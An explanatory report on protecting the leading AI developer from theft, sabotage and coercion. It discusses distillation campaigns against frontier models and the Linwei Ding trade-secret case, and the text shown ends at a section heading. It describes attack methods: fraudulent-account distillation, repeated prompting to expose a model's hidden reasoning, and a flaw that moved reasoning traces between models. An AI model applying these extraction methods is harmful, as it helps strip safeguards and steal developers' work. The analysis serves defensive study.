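# Protecting the first developer of transformative AI from theft, sabotage and coercion

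## Why the leading developer is a target

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and the leading developer is the company or project whose AI systems are the most advanced at a given time. It has trained models, unpublished methods, large data centres and a fairly small number of people who know how to make the whole thing work. Other parties have reasons to copy, damage or take control of these assets. Protecting the developer requires computer security, physical defence, staff vetting and a good deal of legal work, because the attackers with the greatest means are governments, including the developer's own.

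Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, used the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to explain which AI work it meant to fund. It later added that most people who read its definition took it to mean something much smaller than intended. To show the scale of change it had in mind, it charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars. The definition is based on a system's effects. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" direct concern towards systems that are human-like or very general, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes, but a system that excelled at scientific research and did much else badly could still be transformative.

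### What being first might be worth

In most industries, competition erodes a lead of a few months. AI might be different because AI systems can learn to do AI research. As *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts, the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing such machines. Each machine could then design a better one, until machines far surpassed humans. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version of this as one plausible path to 2030. Progress could slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

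AI that speeds up research could widen its developer's lead. Suppose a follower trails by six months when the leader's systems start to make research four times as fast. In the six months before the follower has equally good systems, the leader makes what used to be two years of progress. The follower then speeds up too, so it remains six months behind, but those six months now represent four times as much progress. The technological gap keeps growing only if each advance makes research faster still, or if the leader uses the interval to hold the follower back.

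In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls that outcome a strategic monopoly and distinguishes it from a lesser one, in which a state could subdue its adversaries by conventional or cyber means while their nuclear deterrents still worked. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

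Many people doubt that the leading developer could gain a decisive advantage. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out the usual objection before disputing it. The objection is that sudden jumps in technology are rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and its inventions will spread through trade and theft, so the frontrunner will always face rivals only slightly behind it and coalitions ready to balance against it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the point with numbers in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still command only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with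 Bostrom that a very fast change could be decisive, particularly if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant had argued that a project need only outproduce a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies.

Budgets have grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and a hundredfold gain on $100 billion gives the same result as Christiano's 10,000-fold gain. Turning better AI into power over the physical world is a separate difficulty. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, in an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), argue that predictions of rapid AI-driven technology often rest on gains in AI alone, without serious analysis of how hard the promised machines are to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes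 a slower route to dominance. Even if every country could build frontier models, gaps in deployment and infrastructure might persist and reinforce themselves.

### How long leads last now

Leads at the very top are short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, and the 17 models that followed it in first place up to June 2026 led for a median of about seven weeks. Any higher score counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so the true turnover is somewhat slower. All of these frontier models came from the United States. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

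A second way to measure the gap is to compare closed models, which users reach only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind. For each day from January to late May, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* goes further, concluding from a comparison of private and public benchmarks that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

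In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack against a corporate network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor,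 GLM-5.3, on a different index.

At today's pace, the leader is some months ahead of its followers. That is far from a decisive advantage unless AI research accelerates a great deal, but rivals act on what they fear. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance. A developer can therefore be a target even if the sceptics are right about what its lead is worth.

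### What an attacker can reach

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Training takes an enormous amount of computation (Epoch AI's database has a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-5), but the product is a file. Epoch AI lists one of Alibaba's models at a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of training data, planning to train a model on rented servers there and fly home with it. The engineers owned what they were carrying, but a thief could carry stolen weights just as easily.

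**Algorithmic insights** are the methods and know-how that make training work, including how to prepare the data, which design to use, and which promising ideas failed. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is only in people's heads. It is probably becoming more valuable, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about code and science could tighten the race, which gives a leader reason to stop publishing and rivals reason to spy.

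**Chips and buildings** are the physical targets. Developers train and run models on specialised chips in data centres, which also need power and cooling. Replacement chips are slow to arrive because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. An attacker can also tamper with equipment before delivery. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American project could end up running on hardware and software that the Chinese state has already compromised, and argues that security can't be added later because infrastructure lead times run to years.

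Staff are targets because of what they know and what their accounts can access. An outsider may bribe or threaten them, plant a colleague among them, or offer them a better job. Hendrycks and colleagues call patching known software flaws a "tame" problem, with clear boundaries and a clear test of success. They call insider threats a "wicked" problem, in which each remedy creates new difficulties, such as heavy security slowing the research it protects.

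The developer's **freedom to decide** is a less obvious target. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may use a model, for what purposes, and when to release or withdraw it. Anyone who takes control of those decisions gets much of the benefit of owning the model without copying any files.

### What a stolen model is worth

A stolen model is useless without chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available, and 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A state with fewer chips that stole the best model could not run it on the same scale as the state it robbed. Chinese companies partly get around this limit by legally renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The limit hardly applies to an attacker with a narrow purpose. In AISI's tests, a single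 long attempt at a network attack cost about 85 dollars at the listed price of a leading closed model, so a criminal gang would need very few chips to do harm.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. The lead changes about every seven weeks and followers catch up unaided within months, so a theft advances a rival only by roughly the length of the gap, unless the rival steals again or uses the stolen model for its own research. A longer lead would therefore make the same theft more valuable. Theft would also leave defenders less time to prepare for misuse. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best systems to strengthen their networks before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Theft would shorten that time because a thief who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it unmonitored.

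### Theft, sabotage and coercion

Theft copies an asset, so the owner still has it and may never notice the loss. Sabotage damages or corrupts an asset. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks that disable a data centre. Corruption can be worse than destruction, because a developer may keep relying on a model after someone has tampered with it. Coercion gives the attacker control over decisions about an asset, and may leave every file and building in place.

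Theft, sabotage and coercion can occur together, as when a gang steals data and demands money for its silence, but a defence against one may not help against another, or may even increase the risk of it. Encryption helps prevent theft but doesn't protect against a missile or a court order. A duplicate data centre limits the damage from a missile strike but gives thieves a second place to break into. Moving a project onto a military base would help against both theft and missiles, but would make it harder for the developer to refuse the government that owns the base.

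Four kinds of attacker have a use for these methods. The table gives the most likely use of each against each asset.

| Asset | Criminals | Rival firms | Foreign states | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Steal to sell or misuse | Steal to save training costs | Steal to catch up; corrupt | Demand access; restrict release |
| Algorithmic insights | Steal to sell | Steal to improve own models | Steal to improve own models | Impose secrecy |
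| Chips and buildings | Disable for ransom | Little to gain | Destroy or tamper to cause delay | Control supply and siting |
| Staff | Bribe or blackmail | Recruit for their knowledge | Recruit as spies; threaten | Require vetting |
| Freedom to decide | Extort payment | Little to gain | Threaten sabotage | Direct by contract, order or ownership |

Criminals want money, and terrorists want a tool for attacks that once required a state. A rival firm wants a cheaper route to a competing product, but it risks losing customers and facing legal action, so it will tend to prefer methods it can defend as legitimate. Foreign states have the most options because they can use intelligence services to steal a model or armed forces to destroy a project. A state that lacks the chips to exploit a stolen model may see more use in preventive sabotage, which means damaging a rival's project before it yields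 the feared advantage. Attackers' means differ so much that RAND, an American research organisation, grades security on a five-step scale by the strength of the attacker it could resist.

The home government is an unusual member of the list because it is also the developer's main protector, its actions may be lawful, and officials will usually say they are defending the public. It belongs there because it can take control of the developer's decisions more easily than anyone else can, and because the developer's success gives it a motive to do so. Christiano thought an economically dominant AI firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin seizing other people's.

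## Copying through paid access: the distillation campaigns

A rival firm can copy some of what a leading model does without breaking into the developer's systems. It pays for access, asks the model a great many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it. Since early 2026, American developers, and then the US government, have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale.

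### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". The distiller chooses an ability, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it. A program sends the prompts to the teacher through its API (application programming interface, the channel other software uses to reach a model) and stores every reply. The distiller throws out the bad replies and trains the student on the rest. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's reply. With enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

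A company that distils its own model has an advantage over an outside customer, because it can see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. The customer usually gets only the text. The most useful text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, because it shows the student how to reach that answer. Developers therefore tend to hide the trace or show only a summary.

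The teacher can also score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for this purpose.

The student gains some of the teacher's abilities, but the distiller never obtains the teacher's weights or the algorithmic insights behind them. The distiller needs its own capable model to start from and has to repeat the process whenever a better teacher appears. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, based on the company's own experiments, that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about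 either. According to the same report, the teacher's safeguards don't carry over, so the student may help with requests the teacher would refuse.

### Resellers and fake accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic says that Chinese developers evade this restriction through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen bank cards and API keys taken from legitimate customers. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes over its traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a developer can buy training material without querying Claude itself.

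In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a campaign is hard to spot by looking at accounts one at a time. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than one per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

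Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and from the data attached to requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The alleged numbers then grew. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September counts for other companies: over 23 million for Moonshot from May to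 July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.AI) in June and July.

These figures measure traffic, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it was used for training. Some of it was also used to answer customers. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its Kimi model. Attributing the traffic to a company also takes judgement, because some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Better detection may explain part of the rise since February.

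### The government's accusations

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios conceded that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, although they let foreign firms sell similar products for less. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

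Three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went much further on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that six companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness", have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The table lists the main allegations against each company.

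| Company | Period | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and multi-step tasks, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
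| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and multi-step tasks, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* also lists the main signs that the advisory tells developers to look for. An account may run day and night without the pauses of a human user, or a new subscription may hit its usage limit immediately. A single subscription may handle as much work as a large company would generate. Groups of accounts may act in coordination, or the data that identifies them may suddenly change.

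The advisory gives a lot of detail for a public document, but on a plain reading, some dates in its DeepSeek entry are impossible. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

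The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The scale does suggest that the companies found the data valuable. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published a comparison showing how much worse the companies' models would be without it, which would be needed to establish that distillation is the core. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written between the memo and the advisory, supports sanctions but accepts that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. The advisory added names, dates and lists of models, but these don't settle that question.

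Its claim about official Chinese knowledge is also an inference. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction. It also notes that the agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but don't estimate that cost.

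Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives a narrower account in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He thinks blocking distillation will soon affect some Chinese companies because it disrupts post-training, the stage that refines how a model handles particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, depends on computing power. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used to pretrain a large model, which fits this view.

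By late 2026, American developers had made distillation harder, which provided a rough test of how much Chinese developers depended on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed person who said that better safeguards were partly responsible for delays to Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Yet Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, and Moonshot was more worried about losing access to rented chips abroad. It expected that loss to lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. If Moonshot relied mainly on distillation, one would expect the safeguards to hurt it at least as much as the loss of chips. The test is weak because it relies on a few anonymous sources and the safeguards stop only some of the distillation traffic.

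The companies and governments involved all have something to gain from their version of events. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes. CNN reported that China's embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded. Neither statement, as CNN quoted it, addresses the accounts or the traffic. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

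On the public evidence, several Chinese companies probably distilled American models heavily and gained a useful shortcut in post-training. The claim that their development depends on distillation remains unproven. They may also have benefited from access in other ways. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build its training systems and to research new model designs, which would help a company catch up even if it never trained on Claude's answers.

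### Breach of terms or theft

After Anthropic's first accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The campaigns combine several acts that the law treats differently. A company that pays for answers and trains on them against the seller's terms has broken a contract, though the seller supplied the answers itself. Copyright gives the seller little help, because American law protects the work of human authors and a machine wrote the text.

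Opening accounts with stolen cards or another firm's API keys is a crime, but the immediate victims are the owners of the cards and keys. Extracting reasoning that a model's developer deliberately hides comes closest to stealing from the developer, because the reasoning has commercial value while competitors can't see it and the distiller obtains it by deception. A court would still have to decide whether text that the developer's service sent out counts as a secret.

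Officials have not drawn these lines clearly. The advisory mostly refers to violated terms of use. On the day it appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to act when distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some attacks do not. A bill in the House of Representatives, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would avoid much of the problem by defining the prohibited conduct and authorising sanctions for it. Sanctions might also matter more than lawsuits, since an American court judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the United States.

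### What the defences cost honest users

A developer could stop distillation by refusing to sell access, but then it would have no customers. The measures in the advisory are much less drastic, but they still affect people who have done nothing wrong, partly because the resellers mix distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

Stricter identity checks are the simplest measure. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers exploited most often. Students, independent researchers and new companies must now pass stricter checks before they can use the model.

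Hiding the model's reasoning makes distillation less effective, but it also takes away a customer's best way to find where an answer went wrong. Nor does it fully protect the reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would expose Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked for a larger campaign. In October 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. This could have made distillation cheaper.

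The agencies' most contentious advice is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security, they suggest shallower reasoning, correct answers reached by varying routes, or an inconsistent style. Developers can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, because a warning would prompt a distiller to move to another account. SecureWorld notes that a large business customer or a benchmarking project can resemble a distillation campaign, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers than they paid for. The agencies want developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any change, but a developer can only inform the testers it knows about. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account might publish results for a degraded version.

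Adding random noise to every answer, a technique called differential privacy, avoids singling anyone out, but it makes the model less accurate for all users.

Sharing information between developers would burden users less and make it easier to recognise a campaign spread over several services. According to a Just Security article, developers have exchanged some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but doubts about antitrust rules have limited this. The article proposes official guidance like the statement that American regulators issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information.

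### Whether sanctions followed

Bessent said in September that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies can't ship goods, software or technology without a licence, which the department usually refuses. No sanctions or listings over distillation were publicly known by early December 2026.

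The government had held back before. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025 over other security concerns, but in June 2026 The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported that officials had not added it, for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. They had added no one to the list since October 2025. A listing might not have stopped the distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly aiding China's military, and according to the advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026.

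The House bill would require the government to investigate distillation and publish a list of those responsible, but the president would decide whether to impose sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. According to Just Security, full blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Other Chinese developers could still learn from models that the punished companies had already released.

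The government did restrict access to computing power. Since 19 November 2026, certain data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies have distilled anything. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

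## Theft by insiders: the Linwei Ding case

An employee can steal information about the methods and infrastructure behind a model, which distillation does not capture. While working as a software engineer at Google, Linwei Ding copied the company's confidential files for nearly a year and founded an AI company in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The judge threw out the espionage counts seven months after the verdict, and both sides have appealed.

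### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job included making GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most AI developers use) run efficiently, and it gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, machines and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

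The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors raised the count to more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total after the trial as 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a much smaller figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the pages that contained the trade secrets at issue. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports that 105 documents formed the core of the case.

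Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and the machines and software built around them. Two covered its GPU systems, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covered model weights. Together the documents described how to make thousands of chips work as one computer, an ability every developer of large models needs. The TPU designs could be especially useful in China, where American export controls limit the supply of foreign chips and companies are trying to develop their own.

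Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, was emailing Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

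In November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at a conference run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. That month he circulated a company document that mentioned Zhisuan's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, but "not quite as blatantly".

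### How it went unnoticed

Ding copied the contents of Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Prosecutors say that this helped him avoid immediate detection, though they don't explain how. It probably helped because monitoring software often recognises a sensitive document by its name, its security label or a fingerprint computed from the file, and a PDF made from a note keeps none of these.

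Google had many other controls. It limited the most sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them, logged file transfers, and automatically reduced the network access of employees travelling to China. It also compared door records with network addresses to raise an alert if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use elsewhere. Prosecutors had reason to make these controls sound thorough, because American law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

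On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything he held. He did not mention the earlier files, and Google had not yet found them. He kept his network access for another three weeks. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so after he signed the statement.

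On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had pitched to investors in Beijing five weeks earlier as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Its security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Google's logs had held evidence of the theft for up to 19 months, but the company searched them only after it learned of the pitch.

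### Why the espionage counts failed

The case involved two federal crimes. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, and carries up to 15 years per count. Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of each crime, one for each of seven categories of secrets.

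Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued at trial that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. He also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused him a new trial but postponed a decision on espionage, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

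The order of events decided the espionage question. The theft that prosecutors had charged was over by April 2023, but the evidence of links with the Chinese government came from that autumn, when Ding cited national AI policy in a presentation, applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and planned to serve state-controlled organisations. Chhabria found it hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that his download in December was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

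The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. The acquittal does not extend to the theft itself, but it shows how hard it is to prove a state's role when an employee steals first and looks for backers later.

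On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for the seriousness of the offence. The range may have been low because federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to show when the owner still has the files and no one has proved that a competitor used them.

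On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, as described in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It found that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, a finding that doesn't require proof of intent to help the Chinese government. The department also said MiraclePlus had provided seed capital in return for a stake in Zhisuan, and prosecutors had earlier alleged that Ding signed away seven per cent of the company in such a deal. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

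### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

The files Ding took were mostly engineering designs. A developer's research methods are even easier to carry away, because some can be stated in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of new methods helps nearly as much as tripling the number of chips. Much of that progress came from published research, so a thief would gain only what the leader had kept secret.

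A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but not its insights, because researchers need those for their work and spread them across laptops, shared documents and messages. Someone can leak an insight by describing it at a conference or a party, or by leaving it on a screen that a visitor can see.

Ding's files also contain far less data than a large model's weights. As plain text, 14,000 pages would take up about 40 megabytes, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the two terabytes that a trillion-parameter model can occupy. If a developer limited the data leaving its network so tightly that copying such a model would take a year, all of Ding's pages could still get out in about ten minutes. A limit on outgoing data that protects weights well can therefore do almost nothing to protect insights.

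Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which an attacker might obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a developer's staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Ding's case fits these ratings, which are judgements rather than counts of actual thefts. His job gave him access and a colleague was willing to scan his badge, so he needed no hacking skill.

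### The protections at each level

RAND designed its five-step scale for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a matching one for insights. A developer needs both, because someone who steals a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to make it. A developer might, for example, protect its weights to level 4 but its insights only to level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

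| Level for insights | Main protections | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and current industry practice, with some division of information from level 2 | Small; many leading developers may already comply |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Considerable, but probably workable in an ordinary company |
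| 4 and 5 | Isolated facilities, shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, suppliers who each know only part of the work, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the whole organisation works; may require government help |

The main principle from level 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know everything and few devices store it all. Each higher level divides them more strictly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would take and leave developers to judge which insights justify that protection. They advise any developer that may need level 4 or 5 to start planning now, since secure buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks can take years to set up.

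### What the measures would have caught, and what they cost

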